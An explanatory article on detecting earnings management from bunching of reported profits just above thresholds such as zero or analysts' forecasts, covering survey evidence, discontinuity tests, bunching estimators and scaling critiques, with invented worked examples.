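# Bunching at thresholds as statistical evidence of earnings manipulation

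## Earnings targets and the reason to suspect results that just reach them

In company accounts, bunching is a pile-up of reported profits just past a threshold, such as zero or the profit that stock analysts have forecast, usually with a shortage just below it. Accounting researchers have documented it in the reports of US companies since the 1990s. Many read it as a sign of earnings management, which means accounting or operating choices that managers make to change reported profit. Much earnings management is lawful, but some is fraud. The pattern interests investors and regulators partly because anyone can look for it in published figures. The same reasoning applies to other settings where a cut-off separates success from failure, such as when an AI system's outputs must reach a grader's pass mark.

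### How judgement enters a profit figure

A company's profit is its cash flow plus accruals. Accruals are the adjustments accountants make to assign income and costs to the year they belong to, regardless of when the money moves.

In one year, an invented printing firm receives $900,000 from customers and spends $880,000 on wages, paper and rent, so its cash flow from operations is $20,000. Its accountant adds $100,000 for work the firm did this year but has not yet been paid for. She then subtracts $90,000 of depreciation, because the presses cost $900,000 some years ago and should last ten years, so she charges a tenth of the price to each year. She also subtracts a $10,000 provision for bad debts, because she expects a tenth of the unpaid invoices to stay unpaid. Finally, she writes down a stock of special paper from the $50,000 it cost to the $25,000 it would perhaps sell for now, which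 leaves the firm with a loss of $5,000.

| Thousands of dollars | First estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | 900 | 900 |
| Cash spent | −880 | −880 |
| **Cash flow** | **20** | **20** |
| Work done, not yet paid for | 100 | 100 |
| Depreciation | −90 | −90 |
| Provision for bad debts | −10 | −6 |
| Write-down of paper | −25 | −23 |
| **Profit** | **−5** | **1** |

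Anyone can check the $20,000 of cash against the bank statement. The provision and the write-down are guesses about the future, and another honest accountant might guess differently. If she expects to lose $6,000 on invoices instead of $10,000, and thinks the paper would fetch $27,000, the loss becomes a profit of $1,000 without any money moving. Other figures also depend on judgment. If she assumes the presses will last twelve years instead of ten, the depreciation charge falls to $75,000. A job that the firm finished on 30 December and the customer approved on 3 January might count as revenue in either year, depending on the contract.

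Gains of this kind tend to reverse. If $10,000 of invoices do go bad, next year's profit has to bear the missing $4,000.

The owner could also leave the estimates alone and put off a $6,000 overhaul of the presses until January. Cash flow and profit rise by $6,000 each, so the firm again reports a profit of $1,000. Researchers call this real activities management because it changes what the firm does as well as what it reports.

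### From lawful choice to fraud

Whether the revised estimates are proper depends on what the accountant knew and why she changed them. If the customers' payment record supports a provision of $6,000, she has made a better estimate. Suppose she still expects to lose $10,000, knows that the auditor would accept anything between $5,000 and $12,000, and picks $6,000 so that the firm's bank will see a profit. Auditors would tolerate her figure under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but it misleads the bank, and it is arguable whether the rules permit it. If she books revenue for a job that no customer ordered, and the sum is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, she has committed fraud.

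Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) note in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* that academics and practitioners define earnings management inconsistently, and that the term can cover fraud as well as aggressive choices within GAAP. It seems best to keep "manipulation" for earnings management that breaks the rules or misleads.

The honest accountant, the misleading one, the fraudster and the owner who postponed the overhaul all report a profit of $1,000, so anyone working from published figures would put their firms in the same place in a histogram of profits.

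### The three thresholds and why managers care about them

Researchers usually look for bunching at zero profit, at last year's profit and at the analysts' forecast. Companies that report every quarter compare themselves with the same quarter a year earlier, since many businesses are seasonal. The forecast comes from stock analysts, who publish estimates of a company's earnings per share (EPS, profit divided by the number of shares). Investors treat the consensus of those estimates as the number to beat. *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) cites several studies that found a discontinuity, a jump in the distribution of earnings, at each of the three. Managers can talk the analysts' forecast down, but they cannot change zero and can hardly change last year's profit once they have filed the accounts.

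A survey by Graham and colleagues supports the view that managers want to reach these numbers. In late 2003 they e-mailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives, approached others at two university forums, and left paper copies on the chairs at a conference in New York. About 10% replied, giving answers from 401 companies, mostly from chief financial officers (CFOs). The main results are based on 312 public companies. The researchers told respondents not to consider fraud, and they also interviewed 20 executives.

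Of the executives surveyed, 85.1% agreed that EPS in the same quarter of the previous year was an important benchmark for their company when it reported quarterly earnings. Fewer said the same of the analysts' consensus (73.5%), reporting a profit (65.2%) and the previous quarter's EPS (54.2%). Among companies followed by many analysts, the consensus mattered about as much as the previous year's EPS.

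Their reasons mostly concerned the stock market and their own careers. 86.3% agreed that meeting benchmarks builds credibility with the capital market, 82.2% that it supports the share price and 77.4% that it helps the management team's reputation. Academics had long stressed bonuses and the profit conditions in loan contracts, but respondents were divided on bonuses, with 40.1% agreeing and 30.3% disagreeing, and only 26.5% cited loan conditions. Executives may, as Graham and colleagues concede, be more willing to admit to worrying about the share price than about their bonus, though one did say in an interview, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

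The interviewed CFOs said that missing a target by even a cent or two matters because investors believe a well-run company can always find that much somewhere. Investors therefore suspect that a company that falls short is in deeper trouble than it admits. One CFO compared a missed target to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds more behind the walls. If investors expect every company to stretch its earnings a little, a company that refuses looks worse than it is, so even a scrupulous manager has a motive to stretch them.

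The executives also said what they might do, within GAAP, if they were about to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. Most agreed that they might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance (79.9%) or delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value (55.3%). Fewer would use accounting methods, with 40.4% willing to book revenue this quarter where either quarter was justifiable, 27.9% to draw on reserves, and 7.9% to alter accounting assumptions. They gave these answers soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules on audits and on executives' responsibility for accounts. Managers may have turned away from accounting methods, or they may have become reluctant to mention them, and the survey can't show which.

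One question that Graham and colleagues asked executives comes close to an experiment. They described a company with a 12% cost of capital that could start a project returning 16%, with no more risk than the rest of its business. The project is worth doing, but it would reduce this quarter's EPS by ten cents, and the analysts' consensus was $1.90. The executives gave the probability that their company would go ahead.

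| EPS without the project | EPS with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project costs ten cents in every row. Willingness drops by 21 points when those ten cents take the company from meeting the forecast to missing it, and by only a few points after that, so the forecast itself clearly matters. Other things matter too, because a manager who cared only about the forecast would have no reason to refuse the project at $1.40, where the target is out of reach anyway. Graham and colleagues were surprised that so many still hesitated.

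Lawful choices of this kind can be expensive. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) claimed that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time.

The 2005 survey covers what executives would do, but provides little evidence of how often companies mislead. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) reports a second survey that covers this. Between October and December 2011, the researchers e-mailed about 10,300 finance executives and received 558 replies (5.4%), 169 of them from people who identified their company as public. They asked about earnings management that stays within GAAP but misrepresents performance, again excluding outright fraud. On average, the CFOs estimated that about 20% of companies do this in any given period, and that the typical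 misstatement at such a company is about 10% of EPS.

People often quote the 20%, but it is the respondents' belief about companies in general, and nobody checked it against any accounts. CFOs know their trade and hear how their peers behave, so their opinion deserves some weight, but only one in twenty replied, so the respondents could easily be unrepresentative. The estimate also covers misrepresentation for every purpose. The CFOs thought that 40% of it lowers profit, for instance to build up a reserve for a leaner year, and most of that would not help a company reach a threshold. So an analyst cannot apply the 20% to the companies that report a profit just above zero.

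### What a jump at zero suggests

A company's profit depends on orders, wages, the weather and many other things, none of which makes a profit of $1,000 noticeably more likely than a loss of $1,000. Across thousands of companies, tiny losses should therefore be about as common as tiny profits, and a histogram of earnings should be smooth around zero. Zero matters only to people, so if the number of companies jumps exactly there, it is natural to suspect that some of them adjusted their figures to reach it.

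Suppose the rest of the histogram suggests that 150 companies should have reported a very small loss and 160 a very small profit. This is the counterfactual distribution, the one that would have arisen if nobody had responded to the threshold, and an analyst can only estimate it. The actual counts are 90 and 220, which is 60 fewer companies than expected just below zero and 60 more just above it. Researchers call the extra 60 the excess mass. If managers lifted all 60 from just below zero to just above, they did so at 40% of the companies that were heading for a very small loss. But 160 of the 220 companies with a very small profit would have been there anyway, so accusing one of the 220 at random would be wrong nearly three times out of four, even if earnings management explains the whole jump.

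The gap should also lie close to the threshold, and Burgstahler and Chuk explain why. The benefit of reaching zero is roughly the same however far below it a company starts, because customers, lenders and employees offer better terms to a profitable company. The drawbacks grow with the distance, since the manager must stretch more estimates or give up more good business. At some distance the drawbacks outweigh the benefit, and managers further below zero than that report their losses unchanged. This distance should vary between companies. Auditors of a large company overlook larger sums as immaterial, and its managers have more decisions to adjust, so they can make up a larger shortfall in dollars. Managers of a company in financial difficulty have less freedom to act, and they have less to gain because a small profit would not reassure anyone.

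Hayn (1995), in *The information content of losses*, was studying how share prices relate to profits and losses, using US data from 1962 to 1990, and found too few small losses and too many small profits for a smooth distribution. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, studied this irregularity directly and found it at two thresholds. Small losses were unusually rare and small profits unusually common, and the same was true of small decreases and small increases in earnings from one year to the next. The pattern in earnings changes helps their case because a company whose profit equals last year's can have any level of profit, so a peculiarity of zero profit would not easily explain both patterns.

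Burgstahler and Dichev also found evidence that companies used both cash flow from operations and changes in working capital to reach an increase in earnings. Working capital is largely stock and unpaid customer invoices, less the company's own unpaid bills. The printing firm's postponed overhaul is an example of the first method, and its smaller provision of the second. Burgstahler and Dichev offered two theories of the motive. One is that lenders, suppliers and others who deal with a company may save effort by asking only whether it made a profit, so crossing zero changes how they treat it. The other draws on prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Bunching would occur under either theory, so the histogram alone gives no reason to prefer one.

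An analyst who wants to use such a histogram as evidence has to establish whether the jump is real, what caused it, and, if managers did, at which companies. Any finite sample is uneven, so the first step is a statistical test that compares the bars beside the threshold with their neighbours. The cause is disputed. Two accounting researchers, Durtschi and Easton, have argued that the jump at zero comes from the way their colleagues scaled earnings (divided them by company size) and selected companies. Burgstahler and Chuk wrote their paper to rebut that argument and defend the earnings-management explanation, but they accept that a discontinuity does not identify which companies managed their earnings.

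## Testing a distribution for a jump at the threshold

The usual test requires only a short calculation. Most of the judgement goes into preparing the counts, and careless preparation can hide a real jump or produce a false one.

### From accounts to counts

Researchers start with the profit figure that managers wanted to push past the threshold. This is normally net income when the threshold is zero profit. When the threshold is the analysts' forecast, it is EPS as the analysts define it, which often excludes one-off items such as the cost of closing a factory. If researchers use the wrong figure, companies that just reached the target appear on both sides of it, and the jump is harder to detect.

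The next step is to scale earnings by company size, because a $1 million loss is minor for a large company but severe for a small one. Researchers usually divide earnings by stock-market value or total assets at the start of the year. When Burgstahler and Chuk sorted US companies into four groups by market value, the median company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest group and nearly $2 billion in the largest. A band from zero to 0.5% of market value would cover profits of up to $37,500 at the first of these companies and up to about $9.9 million at the second. Scaling never turns a profit into a loss or a loss into a profit, but Durtschi and Easton argue that it distorts the histogram near zero in other ways.

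The analyst then sorts the scaled figures into bins of equal width. One bin edge must lie exactly on the threshold, and a result equal to the threshold belongs in the upper bin if equalling it counts as success. Burgstahler and Chuk say the width should match the amount by which managers can typically raise earnings. *An Alternative Approach to Detect Earnings Management to Meet or Beat Benchmarks* (Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work on earnings levels used widths between 0.0025 and 0.01, and that most researchers chose the width by eye or by a statistician's rule of thumb. The rule uses the spread of the data and the number of observations, neither of which has much to do with how much a manager can raise earnings.

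Finally, the analyst counts firm-years, each of which is one company's report for one year. The formulas below treat firm-years as independent. But a company that reports a tiny profit six years in a row provides less evidence than six different companies would, so repeating the test with one randomly chosen year per company is a useful check.

### The standardised difference

Burgstahler and Dichev take the bin beside the threshold, subtract the average of the two bins next to it, and divide by the standard error of that difference. Call the count in the tested bin n, the combined count in its two neighbours s, and the number of firm-years in the whole sample N. The difference is

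D = n − s/2

If the distribution is close to a straight line across the three bins, D should be near zero. To get the standard error, imagine each of the N firm-years falling into a bin at random with fixed probabilities. The variance of n is then about n(1 − n/N), and the variance of s is about s(1 − s/N). Burgstahler and Dichev added a quarter of the latter to the former, which would be right if the counts were independent. But a firm-year that falls in the tested bin can't also fall in a neighbouring one, so the counts have a negative covariance of −ns/N. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007), in *An alternative interpretation of the discontinuity in earnings distributions*, added the missing term. Because D subtracts half of s, the covariance enters the variance multiplied by −2 × ½, and it comes out positive:

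Var(D) = n(1 − n/N) + ¼s(1 − s/N) + ns/N

Multiplying this out gives a version that is easier to use:

Var(D) = n + s/4 − D²/N

In an invented sample of 10,000 firm-years, four adjacent bins hold 200, 160, 340 and 300, and the threshold of zero lies between the second and third bins.

| | Small losses | Small profits |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the bin | 160 | 340 |
| Counts in the neighbouring bins | 200 and 340 | 160 and 300 |
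| Average of the neighbours | 270 | 230 |
| Difference D | −110 | 110 |
| Variance of D | 293.8 | 453.8 |
| Standard error | 17.1 | 21.3 |
| **Standardised difference** | **−6.4** | **5.2** |

Without the covariance term the results would be −6.5 and 5.3, so the correction makes little difference here. It matters when the bins hold much of the sample. If the analyst had discarded everything outside the four bins, N would be 1,000, and the result for small losses would be −7.8 without the correction and −6.5 with it.

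A smooth, straight distribution produces a value beyond ±1.96 in about 5% of samples, so chance is a poor explanation for −6.4 and 5.2. The two results aren't independent, however, because the small-loss and small-profit bins are neighbours in each other's tests. A surplus of small profits would push both statistics away from zero even if small losses were no rarer than expected.

Because of the same overlap, 110 overstates how many companies moved. A straight line from the outer bins, 200 and 300, predicts 233 small losses and 267 small profits. The actual count is 73 lower for small losses and 73 higher for small profits, so the excess mass is 73. In the test of small losses, the tested bin is 73 too low, and the average of its neighbours is 37 too high because one of them contains the missing 73 companies. These two differences add up to 110. Averaging the shortage and the surplus gives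 73 with a standard error of about 12, or a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 96, provided that the straight line is right.

### Missed jumps and false alarms

This test can easily miss a real jump. Byzalov and Basu (2019) propose an alternative test in *Modeling the Determinants of Meet-or-Just-Beat Behavior in Distribution Discontinuity Tests*, and they try both tests on artificial data in their online supplement, *Derivation of the distribution of observed earnings in model (1)–(3)*. They drew 1,000 samples from a smooth distribution fitted to real earnings near zero, converted a known share of the small losses into small profits, and ran both tests.

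| Firm-years near zero | Share of small losses converted | Firm-years converted, on average | Samples where the small-loss test found a jump | Samples where the small-profit test found a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 13 | 22.0% | 15.9% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 27 | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| 30,000 | 2.5% | 80 | 59.3% | 42.4% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 160 | 97.7% | 92.3% |

In a sample of 5,000 firm-years where managers turn one in twenty small losses into profits, the test misses the manipulation more than half the time. Finding no jump in a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence against earnings management, unless the suspected manipulation is on a much larger scale.

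The small-loss test does better in every row, but Byzalov and Basu explain that some of its advantage comes from bias. Their distribution curves upwards near zero, and a straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it. Suppose the counts would be 200, 210, 240 and 290 with nobody managing earnings. The neighbours of the 210 average 220, so ten small losses seem to be missing. The neighbours of the 240 average 250, so manipulation must add more than ten small profits before the small-profit test can show an excess. When Byzalov and Basu added no manipulation to the artificial earnings, the small-loss test still reported a jump in 6.6% of the larger samples, where 5% would be correct. More data makes this worse, because the error from curvature grows in proportion to the sample while the standard error grows only with its square root. At a peak, where the curve bends downwards,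 the bias is in the opposite direction.

Researchers can check the result by computing the same statistic for all the other bins in the histogram. If values of −3 turn up where there is no threshold, then a value of −3 at zero is weak evidence of a jump.

### Bins, whole cents and steep peaks

The result can depend on the width of the bins. In the four-bin example, suppose that the rest of the histogram follows the same straight line, and that managers moved the 73 companies from points spread evenly across the small-loss bin to points spread evenly across the small-profit bin. Counting the same companies in wider or narrower bins gives these statistics.

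| Bin width | Small losses | Small profits |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original | −3.1 | 2.4 |
| Original | −6.4 | 5.2 |
| Double the original | −4.5 | 3.7 |

Wider bins include many companies whose earnings were too far from zero to be moved across it. D stays at 110, but its standard error rises. If the bins are too narrow, the bin next to the tested one has also lost companies, so the test compares two depleted bins. Burgstahler and Chuk make both points in defending scaling, since a bin of fixed dollar width will be too wide for small companies or too narrow for large ones. An analyst who tries several widths and reports only the most striking result no longer has a 5% error rate. It is better to choose the width in advance and also report the results for other widths.

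Data in whole cents cause a cruder failure. Suppose exactly 100 firm-years have each possible earnings surprise (reported EPS minus the consensus forecast), from five cents below the forecast to four cents above, so the distribution is flat. An analyst chooses bins 2.5 cents wide. The bin from zero up to 2.5 cents contains the values 0, 1 and 2, which makes 300 firm-years, while the bin just below contains only −2 and −1, which makes 200. The counts across all four bins are 300, 200, 300 and 200. In a sample of 10,000 firm-years, the standardised differences are −5.4 just below zero and 5.0 just above, a highly significant jump caused entirely by rounding. Bins should be a whole number of cents wide, or the analyst can compare the counts at single cents directly. When the threshold is zero earnings, the analyst can avoid the problem by using net income in dollars. Dividing rounded EPS by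 the share price doesn't help much, because zero cents divided by any price is still zero, so those companies stay bunched at zero.

A steep but smooth rise can also look like a jump. Yim (2014), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, observes that histograms of earnings, earnings changes and earnings surprises tend to be shaped like a volcano, with steep sides and a sharp summit, whereas a normal distribution has a rounded top. In Yim's simulations, the density rises steeply but continuously near the target, and looks discontinuous once the analyst sorts the data into bins. In the model behind the simulations, managers hold profits back in good years and release them in bad ones, which moves earnings towards the target from both sides, and auditors reverse some of the adjustments. So if Yim is right, managers are still managing earnings, but a count of companies lifted over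 the threshold would misdescribe what they do.

Narrower bins can help to tell a slope from a jump. In the example, the small-profit bin holds 2.1 times as many companies as the small-loss bin. If the density were rising at a steady percentage rate across the two bins, halving the bin width would reduce that ratio to about 1.5, whereas with a true jump it would stay near 2. Halving the width also roughly halves the number of companies in each bin, so only a large sample can distinguish a slope from a jump. Even then, a slope that is steep enough will look like a jump at any bin width the sample allows.

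### Tests without fixed bins

Economists faced the same problem when they compared people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the exam mark that wins a scholarship. Such comparisons are unsafe if people can choose their side. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design*, built a test for this. The analyst makes a very fine histogram with no bar straddling the threshold and treats the heights of the bars as data points. She fits a straight line to the points on each side separately, giving nearby bars more weight and ignoring those beyond a chosen distance, the bandwidth. Each line is then extended to the threshold. If the lines arrive at densities f⁻ from below and f⁺ from above, the test statistic is

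θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

divided by its standard error, which for a bandwidth h is approximately the square root of (4.8/Nh)(1/f⁺ + 1/f⁻).

In the example's coarse counts, a line through 200 and 160 has a height of 140 at zero, and a line through 300 and 340 has a height of 360 there. So θ is ln(360/140), or 0.94. With a bandwidth of two bins, the standard error is about 0.15, so the jump is again about six times its standard error. This test doesn't use one suspect bin as a benchmark for another, because each side has its own line. But θ is the log ratio of the heights at a single point, so we can't convert it into a number of companies without knowing how far from zero the disturbance extends.

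Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2020), in *Simple local polynomial density estimators*, estimate the density without a histogram. They plot the share of firm-years with earnings at or below each value. The slope of this curve is the density. They fit a low-order polynomial to the curve on each side of the threshold, compare the two slopes at the threshold, and calculate the bandwidth from the data. Their standard errors allow for the bias from approximating the curve with a polynomial.

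Both tests require the analyst to choose a bandwidth instead of a bin width, and that choice can still be wrong. If managers move companies only within a very thin band around zero, a wide bandwidth averages the disturbance with undisturbed data. Both tests also assume a continuous variable. With whole-cent data, a bandwidth below one cent leaves nothing to fit, so the analyst needs a test for discrete values. Such a test assumes that the probabilities of neighbouring values change smoothly and checks whether the count at the threshold fits that pattern. McCrary also noted that the test relies on people moving in one direction. If equal numbers of companies moved up and down across the threshold, the density could stay smooth.

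Degiannakis and colleagues use a different method. They drop observations more than three standard deviations from the mean, sort the rest by size, and fit a polynomial that predicts each value from its rank. They choose the polynomial's degree using a standard criterion that penalises complexity. The fitted values represent earnings without a jump. The analyst then uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers without assuming a normal distribution, to check that the real and fitted values agree overall but differ around zero. On US companies from 2000 to 2020, the standardised difference detected jumps in scaled earnings but only some of them in unscaled earnings, while the new test detected jumps in both. The method avoids arbitrary bin widths, but it depends on the polynomial, and one that fits badly around zero would produce a difference there even without manipulation.

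### Letting the jump vary between companies

An investigator often wants to know which kinds of company bunch more. The obvious approach is to keep the companies close to the threshold and run a logit regression, which estimates how a company's characteristics change its odds of being just above rather than just below. Tokdar, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Density Discontinuity Regression*, work out what goes wrong. If the analyst keeps everything within a distance Δ of the threshold, the logarithm of those odds is approximately

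log(f⁺/f⁻) + Δ × (slope of the smooth density ÷ its height)

Only the left-hand term is the jump; the other term is present even when no firm manages its earnings. In the four-bin example, with one bin kept on each side, the straight line alone gives log(267/233), or 0.13. A characteristic associated with a steeper slope, such as belonging to a profitable industry, will therefore seem to encourage earnings management. A smaller Δ reduces this error but discards data. Tokdar and colleagues show that the best window is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so the sample must be eight times as large for the best window to be half as wide.

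Byzalov and Basu account for the slope by modelling the density of earnings before any management, f*. They assume that a company with a small loss converts it into a small profit with probability P. Away from zero, reported earnings follow f*. Among small losses the density falls to (1 − P)f*, and among small profits it rises to f* plus the density shifted from small losses. Both f* and P can depend on the company's characteristics.

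Byzalov and Basu estimate the model in two stages. They first leave out the bins nearest zero (in their main version, scaled earnings within 0.01 of it) and fit a cubic curve to the rest, out to 0.04 on either side. They then calculate the gap between the actual and predicted frequencies in the omitted bins and estimate the P that best accounts for those gaps. The model assumes that as many companies arrive above zero as leave from below, so a single P has to explain both the dip below zero and the bump above it. Ordinary standard errors would be slightly too small because the curve is itself an estimate, so they correct for that.

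In Byzalov and Basu's simulations with 5,000 firm-years and 5% of small losses converted, this test found the jump in 52.2% to 57.5% of samples, against 36.5% to 44.3% for the standardised difference. Most of the gain comes from linking the dip below the threshold to the bump above it. Removing that link lowered the detection rate by 5.0 to 8.6 percentage points, while replacing the cubic with a straight line over a narrower range lowered it by at most 3.5. These results favour the test because the simulated managers behaved exactly as its model assumes. The test still outperformed the standardised difference in most cases where Byzalov and Basu gave it the wrong width for the disturbed zone.

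Tokdar and colleagues also model the smooth density, and let the data choose the window. They tested the method on about 20,000 shareholder votes on management proposals, which typically need 50% to pass. Far more proposals pass narrowly than fail narrowly. In a logit regression on the 1,598 votes within ten percentage points of the threshold, only the number of analysts following the company made a significant difference to the jump. Their own method confirmed that the jump was smaller at companies with more analysts. It also showed a larger jump at larger companies and where Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, had recommended a vote against.

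The method rules out negative jumps, on the reasoning that no management would scheme to lose. This is sensible when the incentive is clear, but the method is a poor choice for checking places where no jump should exist, because about half of all chance jumps there would be negative and it can't report them.

### The bunching estimator from tax economics

Tax economists can usually see that people cluster at a threshold, and instead want to know how many moved and how strongly they responded. *Do taxpayers bunch at kink points?* (Saez 2010) used clusters of US taxpayers at incomes where the tax rate rises to estimate how much people change their income when their tax rate changes. *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs* (Song 2024) describes the procedure that became usual after Saez's paper. The analyst excludes a window around the threshold, fits a polynomial to the rest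 of the histogram, extends the curve across the window as the counterfactual, and counts the excess mass above the curve.

Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022), in *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, applied this to the return on assets (net income divided by the previous year's total assets) of US public companies from 1992 to 2018. They sorted returns between −100% and +100% into 200 bins and fitted

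count in bin x = polynomial in x + a separate adjustment for each bin inside the window

The adjustments measure how many companies are missing below zero and how many extra there are above it. The analyst still has to choose the degree of the polynomial and the two ends of the window, which Gibbs and colleagues did by searching over combinations of the three. They rejected any combination in which the missing and extra masses differed significantly. For the rest, they drew five random samples from the data, fitted the model to 80% of each and measured how well it predicted the remaining 20%. They chose the combination with the smallest total error.

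They estimate that about 15% of firm-years had moved from a negative to a positive return. When they used operating cash flow instead of net income, the estimate was about 4%, and they attribute most of the difference to accounting choices. They say their use of "manipulation" doesn't imply fraud.

The 15% estimate may be too high. In the distribution that Byzalov and Basu fitted, small losses made up only about 10.7% even of the firm-years close to zero, so moving 15% of all firm-years would require managers to turn many losses that were not small into profits. Gibbs and colleagues fitted one polynomial to the whole range from −100% to +100%, which may well flatten a sharp peak near zero and so count some of the natural peak as excess mass. Requiring the missing and extra masses to match is a useful check, but a badly fitted curve can pass it by being too high below zero and too low above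 it by similar amounts.

Song shows how much the choice of curve can affect estimates in the tax setting. On the US records that Saez had used, the estimated response (the percentage change in income for a 1% change in the share of each extra dollar that people keep) fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree of the polynomial rose from seven to ten. The higher tax rate also changes the incomes of people above the threshold, and the usual method corrects for this only roughly. Song first adjusts those incomes to the levels the model predicts without the higher rate, then fits the curve, and gets 0.41 for almost any degree from five to eleven. With the other assumptions held fixed, using 0.41 instead of 0.30 would lower the recommended top tax rate from 63% to 55%.

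### Why the size of a response needs an assumption

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) proved in *On bunching and identification of the taxable income elasticity* that better curve-fitting can't remove this dependence on the assumed distribution of incomes. Suppose the tax rate rises at an income of $50,000, so that people keep 20% more of an extra dollar below that point than above it, and 1,000 people report exactly $50,000. In the standard model, these people would have earned between $50,000 and $50,000 × 1.2^θ if the lower rate had continued, where θ is the strength of the response. If θ is 0.25, they come from a band about $2,300 wide, which must have held about 430 people per thousand dollars of income. If θ is 0.5, the band is about $4,800 wide and must have held about 210. Nobody can check which density is right, because all of those people now report $50,000.

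The proof generalises this to any positive θ. The incomes reported above the threshold, shifted back by the amount that θ implies, give the counterfactual density above the band, and the incomes reported below the threshold give it below the band. Inside the band, the data fix only the total, 1,000 people. The analyst can always draw a curve with that total that joins smoothly at both ends, so every positive θ fits the data perfectly. Bunching shows that people respond, but estimating how strongly they respond also requires an assumption about the density inside the band. Song assumes that the density is analytic, meaning roughly that its shape in one place determines its shape everywhere else. This is weaker than assuming a particular formula, such as the normal distribution, but it can't be checked against the data inside the band.

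Earnings are a slightly easier case. A company gains something by reaching zero, so manipulation leaves a visible shortage below the threshold as well as a surplus above it. But measuring the shortage still requires an estimate of the distribution without manipulation, which nobody observed. In the four-bin example, the two middle bins hold 500 companies, and the data don't show how many would have been in each bin without manipulation.

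| Small losses if nobody had responded | Small profits if nobody had responded | Companies moved |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 340 | 0 |
| 200 | 300 | 40 |
| 233 | 267 | 73 |
| 250 | 250 | 90 |

An analyst who doesn't trust any single curve can make a weaker assumption and report a range. Song gives a general method for this, which encloses every acceptable counterfactual between an upper and a lower curve. Here it might be enough to assume that managers moved companies only between the two middle bins, and that without manipulation the counts would have risen or stayed level from each bin to the next, starting at 200 and ending at 300. The small-loss bin would then have held between 200 and 250 companies, so managers moved between 40 and 90, before allowing for sampling error. Someone who thinks the true distribution peaks just above zero would reject that assumption, and could defend an estimate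 as low as zero.

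## Ruling out jumps that nobody made

A significant test result means that a jump is too large to be chance, but managers may still have had nothing to do with it. Researchers can create a jump themselves while preparing the data, and tax rules or ordinary business decisions can produce one in honest accounts.

*Earnings Management?* (Durtschi and Easton, 2005) showed that the shape of the histogram around zero depends on what researchers divide earnings by, which companies they leave out, and how profitable and loss-making companies differ in other ways, such as how the market prices them. The paper concluded that these effects probably cause the jump, and that its shape is not in itself evidence of earnings management. Someone can agree that the shape alone is not evidence and still doubt that scaling and selection cause the jump. Most of the later argument has been about the cause.

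### Dividing by share price

Durtschi and Easton found that companies with a small profit per share tend to have a higher share price at the start of the year than those with a small loss. Dividing earnings per share by that price therefore tends to put small profits closer to zero than losses of the same size.

Suppose EPS is spread evenly around zero, with 100 companies for every cent on both sides. Shares in the profitable companies cost $10 and shares in the loss-makers cost $5. An analyst divides EPS by share price and sorts the results into bins half a percent wide. Half a percent of $10 is five cents, so each bin of profits holds 500 companies. Half a percent of $5 is 2.5 cents, so each bin of losses holds 250.

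| Earnings as a percentage of share price | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS in cents | −5 to −2.5 | −2.5 to 0 | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 |
| Companies | 250 | 250 | 500 | 500 |

In a sample of 10,000 firm-years, the standardised differences just below and just above zero would be −6.0 and 4.8. These are nearly as large as in the earlier example, where managers had moved 73 companies, even though nobody has moved any here.

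This histogram has a step at zero, with losses of all sizes thinned out equally. If managers could make up only small shortfalls, there would be a gap just below zero and normal numbers of larger losses. But share prices also vary with the size of a profit or loss, and Durtschi and Easton's second article with the main title *Earnings Management?* (2009) offered that as a simple explanation for the best-known histogram. If the companies losing a cent or two per share have the cheapest shares, dividing by price moves the smallest losses away from zero, while larger losses at companies with more expensive shares stay close to it. That could also produce a gap just below zero.

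One check is to leave out the division. Durtschi and Easton plotted net income in bins of $100,000 and EPS in bins of one cent, and the jump at zero disappeared.

### Why the jump vanished from the unscaled figures

Burgstahler and Chuk replied that the redesigned tests had lost the power to detect a jump. They took US annual accounts for 1990–2009, left out banks, other financial companies and regulated industries, and sorted about 150,000 firm-years into four groups by market value at the start of the year. They first repeated the test with $100,000 bins, then with bins that widened with company size.

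| Median market value | $100,000 as a share of it | Result with $100,000 bins | Matched bin width | Result with matched bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million | 1.33% | Inconclusive | $20,000 | Inconclusive |
| $50.1 million | 0.20% | Jump | $100,000 | Jump |
| $235.2 million | 0.04% | No significant jump | $500,000 | Jump |
| $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | No significant jump | $2.5 million | Jump |

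An invented example shows how narrow bins can hide a jump among large companies. Suppose managers can turn losses of up to $2.5 million into small profits, and do so at a tenth of the companies that would otherwise have reported such a loss. With bins of $2.5 million, the two bins on each side of zero would each have held 1,000 companies, but now hold 1,000, 900, 1,100 and 1,000. The standardised difference for small losses is −4.0. With bins of $100,000, the same four counts are about 36, 36, 44 and 44. The difference is then only −0.5, because each bin holds few companies and the comparison bin to the left is depleted too.

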